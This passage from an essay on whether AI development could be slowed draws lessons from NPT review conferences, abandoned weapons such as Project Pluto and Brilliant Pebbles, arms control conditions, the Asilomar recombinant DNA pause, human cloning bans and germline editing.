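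The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is in poor condition. In May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). American delegates insisted on a statement that Iran can never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities under international safeguards. Mark Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) also describes a deadlock over Iran, after disputes over other regions in 2015 and 2022.

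The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's obligations remain in force without an agreed document, and delegates still expressed general support for them. The attacks may do more lasting harm, because a state that accepts inspections has less reason to think openness will protect it after seeing another inspected state bombed.

### Weapons that states left unbuilt

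Maas's list also includes weapons that their own designers or governments dropped. Five of them show how much depends on the reason.

"Death dust" was radioactive material that an army would scatter to contaminate ground or kill people. The United States and the Soviet Union tested versions after the Second World War. They probably gave it up because it was a poor weapon. The material was awkward to produce and handle, it lost strength as it decayed, and nuclear and chemical weapons were more effective.

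The American weather programme, Operation Popeye, seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to lengthen the rainy season and turn supply routes to mud. Maas says that treaties ended the weather programmes of that era, but Popeye's flights stopped in 1972, five years before the treaty banning hostile changes to the environment opened for signature in 1977. Press exposure and doubtful military results are more likely causes, though the treaty later made it harder to start again.

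Edward Teller proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the largest weapon ever exploded, a 50-megaton Soviet bomb. No target required a bomb that large, and its fallout would have spread beyond enemy territory. The American armed forces showed little interest.

The American nuclear-powered cruise missile, Project Pluto, got as far as successful ground tests of its reactor before the government cancelled it in 1964. By then, ballistic missiles could reach Soviet targets faster and at lower cost, and a test flight would have sent an unshielded reactor through the air. Russia has since revived the idea with a missile called Burevestnik. In October 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, reported that one had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

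Brilliant Pebbles was an American plan from the late 1980s to put a thousand or more small interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles in flight. The government ended it in 1993, most likely because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the cost was hard to justify. Deployment would also have breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the development and deployment of space-based interceptors as part of the missile shield now called Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that a limited constellation would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. It found that cheaper rocket launches had reduced the cost by more than 30 per cent.

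The two revivals are connected, since President Vladimir Putin presents Burevestnik as a way around American missile defences. Both show that restraint can end when its cause disappears. The ban on missile defences lapsed, launches became cheaper and Russia found a new use for a missile that the United States had thought redundant. Death dust and Teller's bomb have stayed abandoned, as far as anyone knows, because they are still not worth having. If governments slowed AI because it was expensive or unreliable, they would probably speed it up again once that changed.

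### What makes arms control work

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons since antiquity to find out why some succeeded. It argues that states are more likely to want a limit if a weapon's perceived horror outweighs its military value, and that the limit is more likely to last if its terms are clear, states can comply and check on each other, and only a few states need to agree. The paper is about military uses of AI, so these conditions apply only by extension to a slowdown in AI development as a whole.

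Military value matters most in whether states give up a weapon, which makes restraint on AI less likely. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have kept them because they are decisive, while most have stopped using gas. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century. Scharre and Lamberth note that armed forces see AI as "game-changing", and that this belief may discourage restraint even if it is exaggerated.

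AI also lacks the stigma that helped states ban chemical and biological weapons. Those bans drew on prohibitions of poison more than two thousand years old, whereas AI has no comparable history and causes no single, recognisable kind of injury. States did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them. A disaster could change how governments see AI, but people who want a slowdown are trying to prevent such a disaster.

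It is hard to write clear terms for an agreement limiting AI in general. Scharre and Lamberth compare "no AI" to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century, and they think limits on particular uses are more promising. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI's strategic value grows by degrees, while a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. A limit on the size of training runs would be clear, though developers with better algorithms could build more capable systems without exceeding it.

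In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers fought, but the rules proved impractical in war and states stopped complying. A limit on training AI models would be easier to obey, provided that each government could control its own companies. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) therefore consider governing AI at home more urgent than international frameworks.

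Verification is difficult because nobody can tell from outside what software a weapon runs, and its owner can change the software as soon as inspectors leave. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because missiles were easier to observe than warheads. Monitoring compute is the nearest equivalent for AI.

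The number of parties developing AI makes the prospects for restraint mixed. A 2024 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that tens of firms and countries were developing AI, far more than the two parties that negotiated most Cold War arms limits. Far fewer are at the frontier, so a small group could agree to slow the most capable systems for a time. Restraint is much easier with one decision-maker, as in Tokugawa Japan. According to Scharre and Lamberth, the shoguns never formally outlawed guns, but they gathered the gunsmiths in one city, paid them whether or not they worked and ordered very few weapons. This lasted until 1853, when American warships arrived with cannon that fired 64-pound shot, while Japanese guns fired shot of six to eight pounds.

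Fear of retaliation sustains many limits on weapons, but mostly limits on their use. Major powers that signed the 1925 ban on using poison gas kept the right to use it if an enemy did so first, and they continued to stockpile it. A slowdown in AI has to restrain development, and if one state resumed development, its rival would probably do the same.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide personally to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But nuclear weapons kill people directly when a state uses them, while much of the harm from AI would come later, from other people misusing a released model. Nuclear policy has no counterpart to releasing such a capability to the public. Non-proliferation also benefits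 from the scarcity of nuclear materials, as AI Frontiers points out, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them, and companies make money by giving many people access.

Gibbons also questions the habit of describing AI as a new Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb. A congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024 to reach advanced AI first. The original was a race against Germany, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war. The Allies established this only in late 1944, and they continued the project.

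## Whether limits on biological research have lasted

Those who might break a limit on biological research are mostly scientists seeking discoveries, companies seeking profit and people who want a child. In that respect, these cases are closer to commercial AI than arms control is. How much weight each case deserves depends on how badly anyone wanted what the limit prevented.

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The monkey virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried about what would happen if he put the hybrid into bacteria that can live in people. Berg held off on that experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a simple way to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, so many more laboratories would soon be able to do such work.

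In July 1974, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Berg and ten other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to pause the experiments they considered most dangerous. These were giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and copying DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses in bacteria. Other recombinant work could continue. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology. No one is known to have broken it.

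About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). The participants agreed to replace the seven-month halt with containment rules graded by risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones required special equipment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would still have to wait.

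In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within three years, as none of the feared dangers appeared, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments needed no special precautions. The practice of matching containment to risk has lasted much longer, and Cobb says that protocols agreed at Asilomar are still in force in the United States.

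The scientists who called for a pause got one, which appeals to people who want to slow AI. It helped that few laboratories could do the work and that most of them depended on the same public funders. Cohen also made researchers who wanted the plasmid he and Boyer had used, a small ring of DNA, promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments. Berg later attributed the success to a narrow agenda of plausible risks that technical experts could address.

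Critics object to that narrow agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, and they invited almost nobody from outside science to help decide. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues that the meeting's legacy lies less in its rules than in the model of self-regulation it established. Blue and Hogan argue that this model lets the people who develop a technology define which of its risks count. The scientists also had a motive to restrain themselves, because they expected Congress to legislate if they could not agree. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes a participant who called the guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know".

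The two readings are compatible, since scientists can sincerely fear an accident and also want to keep politicians out. The critics are right about who controlled the agenda, but a wider group might not have chosen very differently. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to halt the riskier experiments while a board of local residents studied them. The board recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the federal ones, and the council agreed in February 1977. The criticism of the scientists' motives matters more for judging whether restraint is feasible, because they paused some experiments for seven months and in return kept most of their freedom to do the rest.

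Commercial pressure began just after the halt. Cohen and Boyer's universities applied for a patent in 1974, and Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that the National Institutes of Health had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. In 1978, Genentech's scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, while a rival team from Harvard had to take its human DNA to a high-containment military laboratory in England. The guidelines survived this competition, but they had loopholes and did not stop anyone from making insulin.

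Veterans of the Asilomar meeting doubted that it could be repeated. According to Blue and Hogan, participants at a conference 25 years later concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI developers have had such interests since the current boom began. Berg's group also called for a halt before its meeting, when there was nothing yet to sell. The Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 and published principles for AI, but did not call for a pause until 2023, when GPT-4 was already on the market.

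In October 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, asked whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) presents slowing AI as a collective action problem, much like Carlsmith's stag hunt. The problem was much milder in 1974, when a laboratory that waited risked losing credit for a discovery. An AI company that waits may lose customers, investors and staff, and its rivals do not share a single funder that could make them wait too.

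### Reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell the year before. They had put the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 such attempts. Within days, members of the US Congress proposed banning human cloning.

Congress never passed a ban on human cloning. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* attributes this to a dispute over research. Republicans mostly wanted to ban creating any cloned human embryo, while Democrats mostly wanted to ban only cloned babies. The House of Representatives passed the broader ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not act. In 2007 the House rejected the narrower ban by 213 votes to 204. The Food and Drug Administration had claimed authority over cloning in a 1998 letter and said it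 would refuse permission on safety grounds. The New Atlantis also counted seven states that banned all human cloning and ten that banned only the cloning of babies, while more than half the states had no law on the subject.

The same dispute prevented a treaty. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity. It is not binding, and only 84 states voted for it. Britain, which had made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, voted against the declaration because British law allowed scientists to clone embryos for research. By then more than thirty countries had banned all human cloning.

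No one has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. The lack of confirmed births has three plausible explanations, with very different implications for AI. People may have obeyed a norm against cloning, they may have been unable to do it safely, or hardly anyone may have wanted it.

Until recently, technical difficulty could explain almost entirely why no one had cloned a human, because scientists could not clone even a monkey. In 2010 the American biologist Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues reported a cloned monkey pregnancy that ended in miscarriage after 81 days. In January 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques cloned from the cells of a foetus, after putting 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. When the team used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates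 produced two live births, and both infants soon died. A year later scientists at the same institute reported five clones of a young living monkey.

The cloned monkeys show that cloning a primate is possible, so technical impossibility no longer explains why there are no cloned people. They also show how dangerous a human attempt would be, since it might take dozens of surrogate mothers and many of the pregnancies would probably fail. Few doctors would try that even where it was legal. The norm against human cloning has therefore faced a real test only since about 2018. For most of the three decades since Dolly, it forbade something nobody knew how to do. The norm and the danger also reinforce each other, because a ban on human trials prevents anyone from learning how to make cloning safer.

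Demand for human cloning has also been weak. Some people will evidently pay about $50,000 to clone a dog they loved, but fertility clinics can help most infertile couples have a child without cloning, and a clone of a dead child would be a different person with the same genes. This fits Barnett's point that cloning never had well-funded developers. Danger and weak demand seem enough to explain why there are no cloned babies. The norm probably contributed by keeping reputable scientists and investors away, but the case cannot show that it would have held against people who badly wanted to break it.

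### Germline editing

Editing an embryo's DNA is much easier than cloning a person. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, became available in 2012, and laboratories around the world soon learned to use it. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems were resolved and society broadly agreed to it.

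He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable a gene that the virus needs to enter most cells. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls, and a third child was born the next year. The edits had little medical justification, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV during fertility treatment. The New York Times (2026) reported that he calls all three children healthy, but no independent experts have evaluated them.

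Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China had guidelines against pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

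In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a global moratorium of about five years on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Each government would make its own pledge, and afterwards could allow a particular use once it had given public notice, consulted other countries and established broad support at home. Several prominent scientists declined to support the proposal. David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, wanted to keep policy flexible and thought fixed rules would be hard to reverse. Governments did not adopt the plan, though according to a 2020 count, about 75 countries already prohibited such pregnancies and none expressly permitted them.

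In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports their estimate that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. Many of the alliance's members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, making changes that the patients' children do not inherit. These companies would lose little from a moratorium, and another scandal over edited babies could damage their business. A moratorium on advanced AI, by contrast, would apply to the leading AI companies' main product.

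Several companies now want to pursue the embryo editing that the scientists condemned. Preventive, an American company that launched with about $30 million, says it is studying whether doctors could safely correct serious inherited diseases in embryos. It has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under ethical oversight. Bootstrap Bio advertises an interest in intelligence and height, and one of its founders has suggested testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. As of late 2026, none of these companies had announced a pregnancy.

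The main legal obstacle to heritable embryo modification in the United States is a provision of about 100 words that Congress has attached to the annual spending bill since 2015. It bars the FDA from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos. Hurlbut told Undark that the provision has "held a line" and given time for debate. But Congress has to renew it every year, and *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) reports that some members wanted to drop it as early as 2019. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House passed a spending bill in June 2026 that would keep the provision for another year.

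Competition between countries could weaken limits on heritable genetic modification in people. Peter Marks, then the FDA's senior official for gene therapies, said that the United States might have to reconsider its position if other countries allowed the practice, according to Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*. Patent licences reinforce the limits. The Broad Institute, a research centre that controls important CRISPR patents, forbids companies that license its technology from using it to make heritable changes in people.

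The technical barrier is also falling. In June 2026 Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University reported altering two genes in human embryos by base editing, a newer method that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In Egli's earlier work with CRISPR, repair had failed in about half the embryos, and some had lost a whole chromosome. The new experiments caused no such damage, but most of the edited embryos were mosaics, whose cells did not all carry the same DNA. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it could not be sure that the rest of an embryo was healthy.

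The Columbia team did not start any pregnancies, but even laboratory work of this kind had been rare in the United States. In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, gene-editing researcher Alexis Komor describes a "gentleman's agreement" that limited such work and thinks the team may have broken it. Egli disputes her view that the work opens the way to enhancement. Chinese researchers had been base editing embryos since 2017, so the agreement was at most local. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and for traits such as intelligence, will support the next stage of Egli's research.

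Medical demand for embryo editing is tiny, because parents can usually have several embryos tested and choose one without the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would pass on one of 19 disorders to every embryo. Demand for taller or cleverer children could be far larger. At a conference in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, said that enhancement was the only real use for the technology. But the technology cannot yet enhance height or intelligence, which are influenced by hundreds or thousands of genes, and Egli suspects that editing more than about five genes in one embryo would fail.

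He Jiankui's case can show either that a norm was enforced or that one laboratory could break it, depending on what people expect of a norm. The norm did not prevent the births of the gene-edited babies. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none alerted the public. The authorities acted only after journalists uncovered the project and he announced the result himself, so a more discreet scientist might have escaped punishment. Yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has repeated the experiment in the eight years since, although many laboratories have the skills. His prison sentence and the hostility of other scientists are probably part of the reason, along with weak demand and fear of harming a child.

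### Comparing the three cases

The cases differ in how long the limits lasted and in how much pressure they withstood.

| | Recombinant DNA | Reproductive cloning | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Seven months for the halt; a few years for the strictest rules | Since 1997, though nobody had cloned a monkey from a body cell before 2018 | Since about 2015, with one known breach |
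| **Capable actors** | Few laboratories, mostly academic | Very few, and perhaps none that could do it safely | Many laboratories and some fertility clinics |
| **Demand** | Strong among scientists, and soon among companies | Weak | Weak for preventing disease, possibly strong for enhancement |
| **Enforcement** | Pressure from colleagues, then conditions on public funding | National bans with many gaps | National bans, the US spending provision and one set of prosecutions |

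Only the recombinant DNA halt held back something that most of the people involved urgently wanted, and it was by far the shortest. It suggests that leading AI developers could stop some work for several months while they agreed on safety rules, provided the rules let them resume. Even so, the halt lasted seven months, much longer than either of the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026. To keep competitors to the rules afterwards, someone would need the kind of influence that the National Institutes of Health had over its grant holders. Governments could perhaps get it by controlling access to compute.

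The restraint on human cloning has lasted the longest without a violation, but it is the least useful case for judging AI because almost nobody wanted to clone people. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, yet Congress failed to pass a ban because members disagreed about embryo research. Politicians who agree that the most dangerous AI systems should be delayed could also fail to pass a law if they disagree about less dangerous ones.

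Germline editing is the closest of the three to AI, because many people have the skills and investors have begun to fund the work. American restraint depends on drug law, which requires a company to get the FDA's permission before it tests a new treatment on people. Congress can therefore block the whole field by forbidding the agency to consider applications. The United States has no general requirement of that kind for AI models, so Congress would have to create one before it could use the same method. Even then, one determined laboratory could break the limit. He Jiankui's breach put three children and their descendants at risk, which is far less than the harm Korzekwa fears from a single AI system.
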